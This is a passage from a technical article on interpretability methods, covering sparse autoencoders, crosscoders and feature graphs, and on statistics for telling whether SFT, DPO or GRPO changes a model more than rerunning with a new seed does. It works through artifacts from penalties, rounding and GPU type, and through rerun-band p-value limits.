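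Although individual unstable features seldom reappeared, the subspace they spanned together was similar in every SAE. The SAEs may be describing the same subspace with different features, just as many different pairs of axes can describe positions on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much larger, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. Even two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, so the GPT-2 results support the explanation less clearly.

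More training didn't remove the instability, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). SAEs that limit activity with a penalty, instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the activations less accurately.

Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they start from the same weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that SAEs can look stable because they share a starting dictionary, which leaves untested whether training leads them to the same features. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting an SAE's reconstruction error together with how stable its features are across seeds.

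### How crosscoders make shared features look model-specific

Crosscoders have the same problem with seeds, and some are also biased towards finding differences. Minder and colleagues traced this bias to the L1 penalty in the original design. For each active feature, the penalty is proportional to the feature's activation times the combined length of its two sets of output weights.

The first artifact, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in one model. Suppose a feature contributes an amount c to a model's activations on some text, and the crosscoder rebuilds an amount u of it. In a simplified case with one feature, the loss is

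(c − u)² + λu

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at u = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while the same feature with strength 0.15 in the base model shrinks to zero. The crosscoder then appears to show a feature that only the chat model has.

The second artifact, latent decoupling, can affect a feature that is equally strong in both models. (A latent is another name for a feature in an SAE or crosscoder.) If a shared feature has output weights of length 1 for each model, its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, multiplied by its activation and by λ. Two separate features, one for each model, can rebuild the same activations with the same total penalty. Because the loss is the same either way, a concept that both models have may appear as a chat-only feature and a base-only one.

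Minder and colleagues developed a test for both artifacts called latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only feature with activation f(xᵢ) on text xᵢ and output weights d in the chat model, they find the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖βf(xᵢ)d − yᵢ‖²

This β measures how much of the feature is present in y. Minder and colleagues calculate it for each model and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. In the test for complete shrinkage, y is the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not rebuild, but the chat model's y also includes the contribution of the feature under test. In the test for latent decoupling, y is the part that the crosscoder did rebuild. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio is below 0.5.

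In the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, an L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that looked chat-only from their output weights, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on the weights and keeps only a fixed number of active features per batch of texts. Two separate copies of a shared concept would use up two of those active features instead of one, so training favours a single feature. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

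They confirmed the result by adding features to the base model's activations and running the modified activations through the chat model's remaining layers. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific did slightly better.

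These artifacts could easily affect a comparison of alignment methods. If a feature is somewhat stronger in a DPO run than in a GRPO run, an L1 crosscoder may show it as unique to DPO. The feature's strength could differ by the same amount between two DPO runs with different seeds, just by chance.

BatchTopK crosscoders can instead miss real differences. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explain in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that a shared feature takes up one slot but improves the reconstruction of both models, so a feature specific to one model has to be unusually important to be included. They had more success with an SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. It recovered 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

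### One instrument for every run, or a new one each time

Researchers can avoid the noise from refitting an SAE by training one on the base model and applying it to every run. Chen and colleagues did this because they wanted a baseline that didn't depend on an SAE fitted to the models under comparison. They also controlled for the choice of dictionary, rounding and GPU type.

An SAE trained on the base model may have no feature for something that appears only during later training, so researchers should check whether it reconstructs every run's activations equally well. In Chen and colleagues' study, the SAE did so for the base, SFT and GRPO models. Dumas and colleagues used a base model's SAE to look for chat-specific features in Gemma, but the features they found had no clear meaning. The results may also depend on the particular SAE, which researchers can check by repeating the analysis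 with a few SAEs trained from different seeds.

Refitting the instrument for each run allows it to learn new features but adds noise. Suppose the measurement is a set of summary numbers that mean the same thing after every refit, and refitting adds an independent deviation with average squared length τ². The expected squared distance between a run of A and a run of B becomes

|mA − mB|² + σA² + σB² + 2τ²

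The expected squared distance between two runs of A becomes 2σA² + 2τ², and similarly for B. Subtracting half of each within-method distance from the between-method distance still gives |mA − mB|² on average, so the estimate remains unbiased but is less precise.

This no longer works if researchers train one SAE for all of A's runs and another for all of B's, because the refitting noise then adds to the distance between methods but not to the distances within them. If the methods are identical on average, with σA = σB = 1 and τ = 3, runs of the same method will be about 1.4 apart, while runs of different methods will be about 4.5 apart only because they were measured with different SAEs.

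Researchers can measure refitting noise separately by refitting the instrument several times on the same model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does something similar with SAE evaluation scores, running each evaluation five times on one SAE. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by about 3.9s to be significantly different at the 5% level. For one benchmark, s was 16% to 39% of the average score in some settings, so even a difference of 60% of the average could be noise.

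Crosscoders normally need refitting for every pair of models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. They trained it three times with different seeds. All three had a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but only two had a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The models were the same each time, so a feature's absence from one crosscoder is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

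### Running the whole procedure on two runs of one method

The most direct way to test an instrument is to give it two runs of the same method. For a crosscoder comparison of DPO and GRPO, the steps would be:

1. Train at least two runs of each method with different seeds.
2. Fit a crosscoder to a DPO run and a GRPO run, and count the features that appear specific to one of them.
3. Fit crosscoders to two DPO runs and to two GRPO runs, with the same texts, settings and thresholds, and count again.
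4. Refit each crosscoder with new seeds to see how much the counts change.

Suppose the crosscoder finds 60 run-specific features between DPO and GRPO, 45 between the two DPO runs and 50 between the two GRPO runs. Most of the 60 would probably have appeared even if both runs had used the same method. If researchers also test whether changing a feature's activation changes the model's answers, they should run the same test on the same-method pairs. Two runs of the same method can also differ in ways that affect behaviour, so passing this test doesn't show that the method caused the difference.

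Chen and colleagues note that researchers could compare crosscoder features with reruns in the same way as their own measurements. They haven't tried this themselves, and no published study seems to have done it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *Delta-Crosscoder*, comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wanted to know whether their crosscoder, designed to detect small changes from narrow fine-tuning, would also find changes that weren't there. For each feature, they divided the length of one model's output weights by the sum of both models' lengths, so 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both. Every feature that the crosscoder could have made model-specific scored between 0.492 and 0.506.

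This is good evidence that fitting the crosscoder doesn't create differences where none exist. But identical copies have identical activations on any text, while two reruns differ slightly almost everywhere. So the test can't show how many features would look specific to one of two reruns, which is the number needed to compare methods.

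## Scoring a training effect against reruns: a worked study

Chen and colleagues measured how far SFT, DPO and GRPO each moved a model from its base, and compared those distances with the distances between reruns. They measured distance using graphs of which SAE features tend to be active together. Most of their runs started from Qwen3-1.7B, and the training data taught function calling, in which a model answers a request by writing a command for another program to execute. Building one graph took less than ten minutes on a single GPU, so the measurement is quick to repeat once the models are trained.

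### The procedure

1. Train several runs of each recipe from the same base model, changing only the seed.
2. Give the base model and every run the same 500 short passages of ordinary text, and record the activations on the last token of each passage at layers 14 and 22.
3. Convert the activations into features with one SAE per layer, both trained on the base model alone.
4. For every pair of a layer-14 feature and a layer-22 feature, calculate how strongly the two are active together. This is the weight of the edge between them.
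5. Keep the 10,000 edges with the largest weights.
6. Measure the distance from the base model's graph to each run's graph.
7. Measure the distance between the graphs of every pair of runs of the same recipe.

The weight of the edge between features i and j is

wᵢⱼ = (1/500) × Σₓ zᵢ(x) zⱼ(x) 1[(i, j) ∈ Tₓ]

Here zᵢ(x) is the activation of layer-14 feature i on passage x, and zⱼ(x) is the activation of layer-22 feature j. Each SAE has 50 active features at a time, so a passage gives at most 2,500 products above zero. Tₓ is the set of the 2,000 pairs with the largest products, and the last factor is 1 for pairs in that set and 0 for all others. If a pair is in Tₓ with a product of 10 on 100 of the passages and is outside Tₓ on the rest, its edge has a weight of 2.

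The distance between two graphs with edge sets E and E′ is one minus their Jaccard overlap:

D = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|

If two graphs have 10,000 edges each and 300 of the edges in one are missing from the other, they share 9,700 edges and have 10,300 distinct edges in total. The distance is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or 0.058. A run's displacement is its distance from the base model.

Four runs give six seed pairs, and the range of their distances is the recipe's rerun band. A run is outside the band if its displacement is larger than all six distances. The models share one SAE per layer, which makes the comparison possible because edge (i, j) refers to the same two features in every model.

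### Results

| Model and recipe | Distances between reruns | Displacement from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen, SFT of all weights | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with LoRA | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
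| Qwen, DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, GRPO of all weights | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The first row includes the original SFT run, which Chen and colleagues trained before the four seeded reruns that define the band. That run lies 17.8 standard deviations beyond the mean distance between reruns. They use this number only to describe the size of the effect, because the six distances between reruns come from four runs and aren't independent. A later band of 20 SFT runs led to the same conclusion.

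The Llama result is a replication on a larger model from another family, with different SAEs. Chen and colleagues fixed the layers, recipe and decision rule before they had any Llama measurements. The smallest displacement was 1.7 times the largest distance between reruns.

These distances also show how consistently a recipe changes the graph. An average SFT run loses about 306 of the base model's edges and gains as many new ones, for a total of about 612 changes. Two SFT runs differ from each other in about 362 edges, so they share (612 + 612 − 362)/2 = 431 changes, or 70% of each run's changes. If the base model were just like another rerun, all the distances would be about equal and this share would be one half. The share is 51% for DPO at 29 steps and about half for GRPO.

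The DPO runs were so close to the edge of their band that the count of runs outside it means little. Their average displacement was 0.0327 after 12 steps, 0.0329 after 29 and 0.0342 after 60. The count also depends on the measurement. At 29 steps, Chen and colleagues found no DPO runs outside the band with CKA, one with the graph, two with the plain distance between activations and three with average feature activations. Every SFT run was outside its band on all four measurements.

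### Each recipe needs its own band

When SFT updated all the weights, with the same data, number of steps and learning rate, reruns were about three times as far apart as with LoRA. Someone who judged the LoRA runs against the all-weights band would have concluded that LoRA had no detectable effect, because its displacement of about 0.06 is below the whole band.

An early version of the study used a borrowed band in this way, comparing SFT with the spread of the GRPO runs. Chen and colleagues then trained the SFT reruns and used their spread instead. The conclusion didn't change, because the two bands happen to have similar widths.

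Unlike the SFT reruns, the first DPO reruns all saw the data in the same order, which tends to narrow their band and makes it easier for DPO to appear to have an effect. Chen and colleagues therefore trained four more DPO runs for 29 steps, shuffling the data separately for each. The standard deviation of the distances between reruns rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and none of the four runs was outside the new band.

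The GRPO band, by contrast, may be too wide, so a real effect could fall inside it. Its runs trained for between 100 and 300 steps, and one had an extra reward term, so some of the distance between them comes from these differences in training. Only one pair matched in both recipe and number of steps. The original GRPO run is missing from the table because Chen and colleagues had deleted the model and couldn't rebuild its graph.

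To reduce the problem, the study compared three GRPO runs that had all reached 300 steps with the same reward. The mean displacement and the mean distance between runs were both 0.0373. This comparison is fairer, but it includes only three runs, and the graphs came from different types of GPU, which turned out to matter.

### Patterns that were already in the base model

In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the total edge weight. To test whether such concentration could arise by chance, Chen and colleagues shuffled the weights among the edges of the base graph. The top 1% then received an average of 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A researcher who examined only the GRPO model could easily have reported the concentration as a highly significant effect of reinforcement learning.

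But the base model's figure was 42.7%, so nearly all of the concentration was there before reinforcement learning. The shuffling test couldn't reveal this because it only rules out chance. The matched-base control is to calculate every statistic on the base model too, with the same SAE and texts, and to attribute only the change to training.

Some statistics can't change between models. Researchers often use the average number of active features to test whether training makes a model's features sparser. The Qwen SAEs always keep exactly 50 features active, so the average was 50 for every model and would have looked perfectly stable.

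Chen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that concentration grows with model size. An early draft reported a rise from 51.1% to 84.0% between models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The lower figure came from a model with 70 million parameters and was the share held by the top 1% of active features, while the higher figure was for the top 1% of the whole dictionary. The larger model's dictionary was also twice as wide, so 1% of it included twice as many features. The two Qwen models scored 0.728 and 0.719 on a measure of inequality that doesn't depend on the dictionary's width.

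### Checking that the measurement can detect something

A measurement that finds no effect of GRPO may be too insensitive to detect one. SFT served as a positive control, a case in which the measurement should find an effect. On ordinary text, the graph clearly distinguished SFT from its reruns, so it can detect at least some effects of training.

The control was most useful when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 500 function-calling prompts, the kind of text on which the models had trained. The distances between GRPO runs ranged from 0.181 to 0.333, and the displacements of both the GRPO model (0.254) and the SFT model (0.288) fell inside that range. Without the SFT result, the GRPO result might have suggested that GRPO leaves no trace even on its own task. The distances between runs varied about 25 times as much on these prompts as on ordinary text, and the smallest shift the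 analysis could have flagged was about three times the shift SFT had caused on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues concluded that this version of the measurement was uninformative and drew no conclusion from it about GRPO.

They also tested whether the result depended on what the SAE had learned. They replaced its features with 32,768 random directions, kept about 50 active at a time, and rebuilt the graphs. With the random directions, SFT was 16.4 standard deviations from the mean of the GRPO reruns, compared with 15.9 with the trained SAE. The displacement is therefore a property of the activations and isn't evidence about the SAE's features in particular. They tried only one set of random directions, on the original graphs, so the test doesn't show how much the result would vary with another set.

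Describing what changed still requires the trained features. The base model and all six GRPO runs had 138 edges that the original SFT run lost, and 86 of these led to the same layer-22 feature, which responds to numbers, white space and markup. The random directions can't confirm this description because they have no comparable meaning.

### A large score produced by rounding

Chen and colleagues originally reported an even larger effect of SFT, with a score of −30.7. They had compared the graphs by the cosine similarity of their edge weights, which uses the strength of each edge as well as its presence. To calculate the score, they subtracted the mean similarity between reruns from the base-to-SFT similarity, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the similarities between reruns. The reruns were again GRPO runs.

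The similarities were saved to four decimal places. The 15 pairs of GRPO runs had only three values, 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991, with a standard deviation of 0.000046. The similarity between the base and SFT models was 0.9976, about 0.0014 lower. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation gives a score of about −30. But rounding can change any of the similarities by up to 0.00005, which is more than the standard deviation, so the size of the score depends largely on how the similarities were rounded.

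Their precision rule is to calculate such a score only if the standard deviation between reruns is larger than the last decimal place recorded. The Jaccard distance passes, with standard deviations more than ten times that size. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the cosine distances at full precision, every SFT run was still outside the SFT band, so the effect was real, although the score of −30.7 was not a meaningful measure of its size.

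### A trend produced by the choice of GPU

After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues found that their base graph was 0.0367 away from a newly built copy, about the distance between two reruns, although the model, texts, SAE and code were the same. They traced the difference to the type of GPU. Graphs rebuilt on the original type were identical to the first versions, but the same graphs rebuilt on a newer type, the H200, were 0.03 to 0.037 away. This is probably because the GPUs round low-precision calculations differently, which changes the order of edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff.

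The original study built the base graph on one type of GPU and most of the run graphs on others. This hardware difference affected comparisons between the base and the runs more than comparisons between reruns, and it produced an apparent trend in DPO.

| DPO training steps | Runs outside the band, mixed GPUs | Runs outside the band, one GPU type |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 29 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
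| 60 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Chen and colleagues first built their graphs on a mix of GPU types, and the effect of DPO seemed to emerge as training continued. They withdrew that conclusion after rebuilding the graphs on H200s, and they now build every graph in a comparison on the same type of GPU. All the SFT runs stayed outside their band.

At 29 steps, the DPO displacements were 0.0323 to 0.0365 when the comparison mixed GPUs and 0.0317 to 0.0356 when it did not. If DPO and the choice of GPU had altered different edges, the mixed comparison would have given about 0.07, roughly the sum of their separate displacements. Probably both mostly affect the same edges, which are so close to the cutoff that almost any small disturbance reorders them. This would also explain why 60 steps of DPO moved the graph barely further than 12 did.

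If so, much of the measured displacement for DPO, and perhaps for GRPO, reflects how sensitive the graph is to tiny changes and is weak evidence of what the model learned. Chen and colleagues separately checked that DPO had moved the graph, but they required only that the displacement exceed 0.0054, a measure of the SFT band's width. The displacement from switching GPUs would have passed that check. A better test would be to add a little random noise to the base model's weights, rebuild the graph and measure how far it moves.

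### SFT and DPO after the same number of steps

SFT can also be compared with DPO directly, without a rerun band. After 29 steps, the SFT displacements ranged from 0.0571 to 0.0615 and the DPO displacements from 0.0317 to 0.0356. The gap between these ranges is about five times the width of either one, and the average SFT displacement is 1.8 times the average DPO displacement. The four DPO runs with separately shuffled data had displacements of 0.0330 to 0.0340, so the fixed data order doesn't explain the gap.

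This is good evidence that the two recipes differ, but they used different learning rates, dropout and data as well as different objectives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's tenfold lower learning rate probably reduced its displacement. Training with DPO for longer didn't close the gap, but that doesn't show what a higher learning rate would have done.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the learning rate can matter. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on solutions to mathematics problems with several methods. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the weight update about three times as long. The DPO update, trained at a tenth of the SFT learning rate, was about one-thirteenth as long as the SFT update. The learning rate may therefore account for part of that difference, with the rest due to the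 objective or to DPO's much smaller dataset. These are distances between weights, so the proportions may not hold for the graph.

The SFT displacement may also be specific to narrow training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that researchers can identify the subject from those biases. Chen and colleagues note that their 900 function-calling examples are narrow in this sense, so their SFT result may reflect the same effect. Reruns can't rule this out, because every run trained on the same examples. SFT on a broad mixture of instructions might move the graph much less consistently.

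### Equal distances, different directions

Two methods can move a model equally far from its base but in different directions. One might change how the model handles dangerous requests while the other changes how it formats its answers.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on reversed preferences, so that some runs learned to prefer harmful answers and others unhelpful ones. After the same number of steps, the weight updates of the two kinds of run had the same size profile, but they differed in direction and in how each update was spread over its main components. The largest component of variation among the updates separated the two objectives perfectly and had almost no correlation with the length of training.

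All of Paul's DPO runs used the same seed, so the initial adapter weights were probably the same. The experiment shows that objectives can separate when the starting point is fixed, but not whether they would still separate if the seed varied. The results of Nikolich and colleagues give reason to check.

Nikolich and colleagues' main comparison also used a single seed. The SFT update had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update from a variant of SFT that trains only on correct solutions, but only about 0.06 with the DPO update. When they repeated the same method with a second seed, the two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. By this measure, two SFT runs can be almost as unrelated as SFT and DPO, so the low similarity with DPO doesn't by itself show that DPO does something unrelated to SFT.

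As in the brain-encoding runs, the cause is LoRA's random starting matrix, which largely determines which inputs an update responds to. The main direction in which the update changes each layer's output had a similarity of 0.99 between the two SFT seeds, but only 0.11 between SFT and DPO. This is much better evidence that the two recipes push the model in different directions, because the two SFT runs agree on this measurement. A high similarity between two DPO seeds would strengthen the evidence, since DPO's output direction might vary from run to run.

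### The full table of distances

Researchers can compare both the size and direction of changes by measuring the distance between every pair of models. With a base model and four runs each of methods A and B, there are 36 distances.

| Distances | Number | What they reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Base to A | 4 | How far A moves the model, plus A's seed variation |
| Base to B | 4 | How far B moves the model, plus B's seed variation |
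| A to A | 6 | A's seed variation |
| B to B | 6 | B's seed variation |
| A to B | 16 | The gap between the methods, plus both kinds of seed variation |

Comparing displacements uses only the first two rows, and adding a rerun band also uses the next two. The distances from A to B show whether the methods move the model to the same point.

When two graphs have the same number of edges, a convenient way to compare them is to count the edges that appear in only one of them. If we write each graph as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every edge it contains, this count is the squared distance between the lists. We can therefore compute the earlier estimate of the squared gap between methods directly from these counts, by subtracting half of each within-method mean from the between-method mean.

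The same counts give the direction. Let S_AB be the average number of changes from the base that a run of A and a run of B have in common:

S_AB = (mean base-to-A count + mean base-to-B count − mean A-to-B count) / 2

S_AA and S_BB are the corresponding numbers for two different runs of the same method. The estimated cosine between the average changes that the two methods make is

S_AB / √(S_AA × S_BB)

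Suppose every run differs from the base in 600 edges, and any two runs of the same method differ in 360. Then S_AA and S_BB are both (600 + 600 − 360)/2, or 420. The table shows three possible results for the distances between methods. A researcher who compared only displacements and rerun bands could not tell the three apart.

| A-to-B count | Changes in common | Estimated squared gap | Estimated cosine | F |
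|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 420 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 780 | 210 | 420 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 840 | 0.0 | 10.3 |

The methods make the same changes on average in the first row and change entirely different edges in the last. Dividing by S_AA and S_BB matters because two runs of A have only 420 of their 600 changes in common. Without it, two identical methods would appear to have a cosine of 0.7.

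The last column is the statistic from permutational multivariate analysis of variance (PERMANOVA), a test of whether groups differ that needs only a table of distances. It is

F = (SS_between / (g − 1)) / (SS_within / (n − g))

where g is the number of methods and n is the total number of runs. To find SS_within, researchers add up the squared distances between runs of each method, divide by that method's number of runs, and sum the results. SS_total is the same calculation with all the runs treated as one group, and SS_between is SS_total minus SS_within. To judge whether F is unusually large, they reassign the method labels among the runs and recalculate it each time.

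PERMANOVA can also give a significant result when two groups have the same average and differ only in spread. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied the test to a model's activations and, for this reason, interpreted F as a difference between averages only at layers where a second test found no significant difference in spread. With four runs per method, that second test would miss most differences, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the spreads are equal. Training the same number of runs for each method helps more, because F then stays near 1 on average if only the spreads differ. Researchers should also report the A-to-A and B-to-B distances separately.

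An edge graph can't show that two methods have opposite effects. Training can only remove an edge the base graph contains or add one it lacks, so the true cosine is never negative. If A strengthens an edge in the base graph and B weakens it until it drops out, only B's change is visible. Average feature activations can go up or down, so they are better for detecting opposite effects. The same formulas apply, with squared distances in place of the counts.

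Chen and colleagues published their graphs, so anyone can calculate the 16 distances between their SFT and DPO runs without training another model. Both sets of runs used seeds 0 to 3 and the same adapter shape, so the four pairs that share a seed probably also share their initial adapter weights. It would be safer to use only the other 12 pairs.

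## How many runs each method needs

Five or six runs of each method are a reasonable minimum for comparing two methods, if researchers have chosen one measurement in advance and the methods differ on it by at least twice the standard deviation between reruns. Researchers need many more runs to detect a smaller gap, search through thousands of features, or test one recipe against its base model.

### The limit on what a rerun band can show

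All of Chen and colleagues' SFT runs were outside their rerun band, and the original run was 17.8 standard deviations from the band's mean. But they proved that four reruns can't support a p-value below 0.2, even when the deviation is this large.

The null hypothesis is that training changes the model no more than a new seed does, so the base model behaves like one more run. The base and the k runs are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any result. Under this hypothesis, the probability that all k runs fall outside the band is at most 1/(k + 1).

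For the proof, we call one of the five models (the base and four runs) the odd one out if its distance from each of the other four is larger than every distance among those four. All four runs fall outside the band exactly when the base is the odd one out. At most one model can be the odd one out. If the base and run 1 both were, the base would be further from run 2 than run 1 is, and run 1 would be further from run 2 than the base is, which is a contradiction. Under exchangeability, each of the five models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that the base is can be at most 1/5.

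This argument uses only the order of the distances, so the limit is the same whether the runs are just outside the band or a hundred times as far away. The size of an effect is still evidence, but converting it into a smaller p-value requires assuming how the distances are distributed. Without that assumption, reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires 19 reruns, all outside the band.

If only some of the runs fall outside, the evidence is weaker. A single run picked in advance can have a probability as high as 1/k of falling outside. The proof also implies that the probability of at least one run falling outside can be as high as 2/(k + 1), or 0.4 with four runs. DPO's counts of one and three runs out of four are therefore weak evidence, and they also depend on the choice of GPU.

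The null hypothesis is a simplification, because every run starts from the base. Suppose training only pushed each run a similar distance in its own random direction. Two runs would then be about √2 times as far from each other as from the base, as in the brain-encoding experiment, and the true probability of the base being the odd one out would be close to zero, far below 1/(k + 1). Chen and colleagues don't claim that their limit is conservative in this way for distances between graphs.

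### Twenty runs and 190 distances

Comparing every pair of seeds across k runs gives k(k − 1)/2 distances, so four runs give six and 20 runs give 190. Each run contributes to k − 1 of these distances, so a single unusual run changes many of them at once. The distances are therefore not separate observations, and treating them as such would wrongly lower the limit to 1/7 for four runs and 1/191 for 20.

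Suppose 5% of runs end up far from all the others. If the base behaves like another run, there is a 1.8% chance (0.05 × 0.95²⁰) that it is one of these unusual models and none of the 20 reruns are. All 20 runs would then be outside the band even though training had no effect of its own. That chance is more than three times 1/191 but below the correct limit of 1/21.

Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs. The 190 distances between them ranged from 0.0298 to 0.0390, a band about two and a half times as wide as with four runs. Adding runs can only widen the band, which makes the test stricter. All 20 runs were still well outside the band, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21, or 0.048.

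Adding a second base model can strengthen such a result with fewer runs. The Llama replication also had four runs, all outside their own band. If SFT had moved neither model beyond its seed noise, the probability of both results would be at most 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.04. The two models took eight runs in total, compared with 19 on a single base. However, the combined result is evidence only that SFT moved at least one of the two models.

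### Comparing two methods by swapping labels

If two methods are equivalent, the method labels on their runs are arbitrary, so researchers can compare the methods with the PERMANOVA test without assuming that the base model behaves like a run. They recalculate the test's F statistic for every assignment of labels that keeps the same number of runs for each method. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that give an F at least as large as the F from the real assignment.

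Suppose the measurement is a single number, with values of 0, 2 and 4 for method A and 3, 7 and 8 for method B. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. One of these splits, with 0, 2 and 3 in one group and 4, 7 and 8 in the other, separates the groups better than the real split does. Counting the real split as well, the p-value is 2/10.

With n₁ runs of one method and n₂ of the other, there are (n₁ + n₂)!/(n₁! n₂!) ways to assign the labels. If the numbers are equal, exchanging the two labels leaves F unchanged, so at least two assignments match the real result. The smallest possible p-value is then

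2 × n₁! × n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

The table compares this limit with the limit for one recipe against its base. The last column applies when both methods use the same seeds.

| Runs per recipe | One recipe against its base | Two methods, different seeds | Two methods, shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
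| 6 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Chen and colleagues used the same formula to compare how far SFT and DPO moved the model. Every SFT run moved further than every DPO run, which, with four runs per method, gives a p-value of 1/35, or 0.029. They chose this test after seeing the results, so the p-value is somewhat too low.

It also assumes that any of the eight runs could have carried either label, which may not hold here because both methods used the same seeds. When runs are paired by seed, researchers should swap labels only within each pair. With k pairs there are 2ᵏ ways to do this, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ, or 0.125 for four pairs.

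Shared seeds can still be worthwhile, because comparing within pairs removes variation that affects both methods equally. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant called VEPO, using the same three seeds for both. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average scores on six mathematics tests had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO. VEPO's lead varied much less, at 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. A paired t-test on these leads gives p = 0.002, whereas a test that swaps the method labels within pairs can't give a p-value below 0.25 with only three pairs. The t-test can go lower because it assumes that the leads are normally distributed, which three values are too few to check.

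A small p-value from swapping labels may also reflect a difference in spread. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports such differences for three base models, each trained by five post-training procedures with three seeds. The researchers scored how much each model agreed with Democratic political positions. On all three base models, the scores varied less between seeds after DPO than after SFT. Across models and procedures, the typical standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. When the measurement is a single number, researchers can use Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads.

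### How precisely a few runs measure the spread

Researchers who want to say how large a gap is compared with seed noise need an estimate of the noise, and a few runs give a poor one. Suppose the measurement is a single number that varies normally between runs, and n runs have a standard deviation of s. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

s × √((n − 1)/b) to s × √((n − 1)/a)

Here a and b are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For four runs, a is 0.216 and b is 9.35, so the interval for the true standard deviation is 0.57s to 3.7s. If four runs have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 3 between two methods could be more than five true standard deviations or less than one.

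The next table gives this interval for other numbers of runs. Its last column gives the gap between methods, in true standard deviations, that a two-sided t-test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Runs per method | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.0 |
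| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 0.9 |

A distance that adds up many independent deviations is more stable than a single number. If runs vary equally in ten independent directions, four runs give a confidence interval for the standard deviation of 0.80 to 1.34 times the estimate. This may be why the largest of the six distances between Chen and colleagues' first SFT reruns was only 11% larger than the smallest.

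Researchers can also combine estimates from several similar recipes. The study of value preferences applied each training procedure to eleven data mixtures, with three seeds per mixture, and averaged the seed variation over the mixtures. If the seed deviations were independent across mixtures, this would give 22 degrees of freedom instead of two, and an interval of 0.77 to 1.42 times the estimate. The real precision is probably lower, because a given seed may affect every mixture similarly.

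These intervals can be badly wrong when runs fall into separate groups, as the BERT runs did, because a few runs may all come from one group. If a quarter of a recipe's runs belong to one group and the rest to another, four runs will all come from the same group 32% of the time, and ten runs will 6% of the time.

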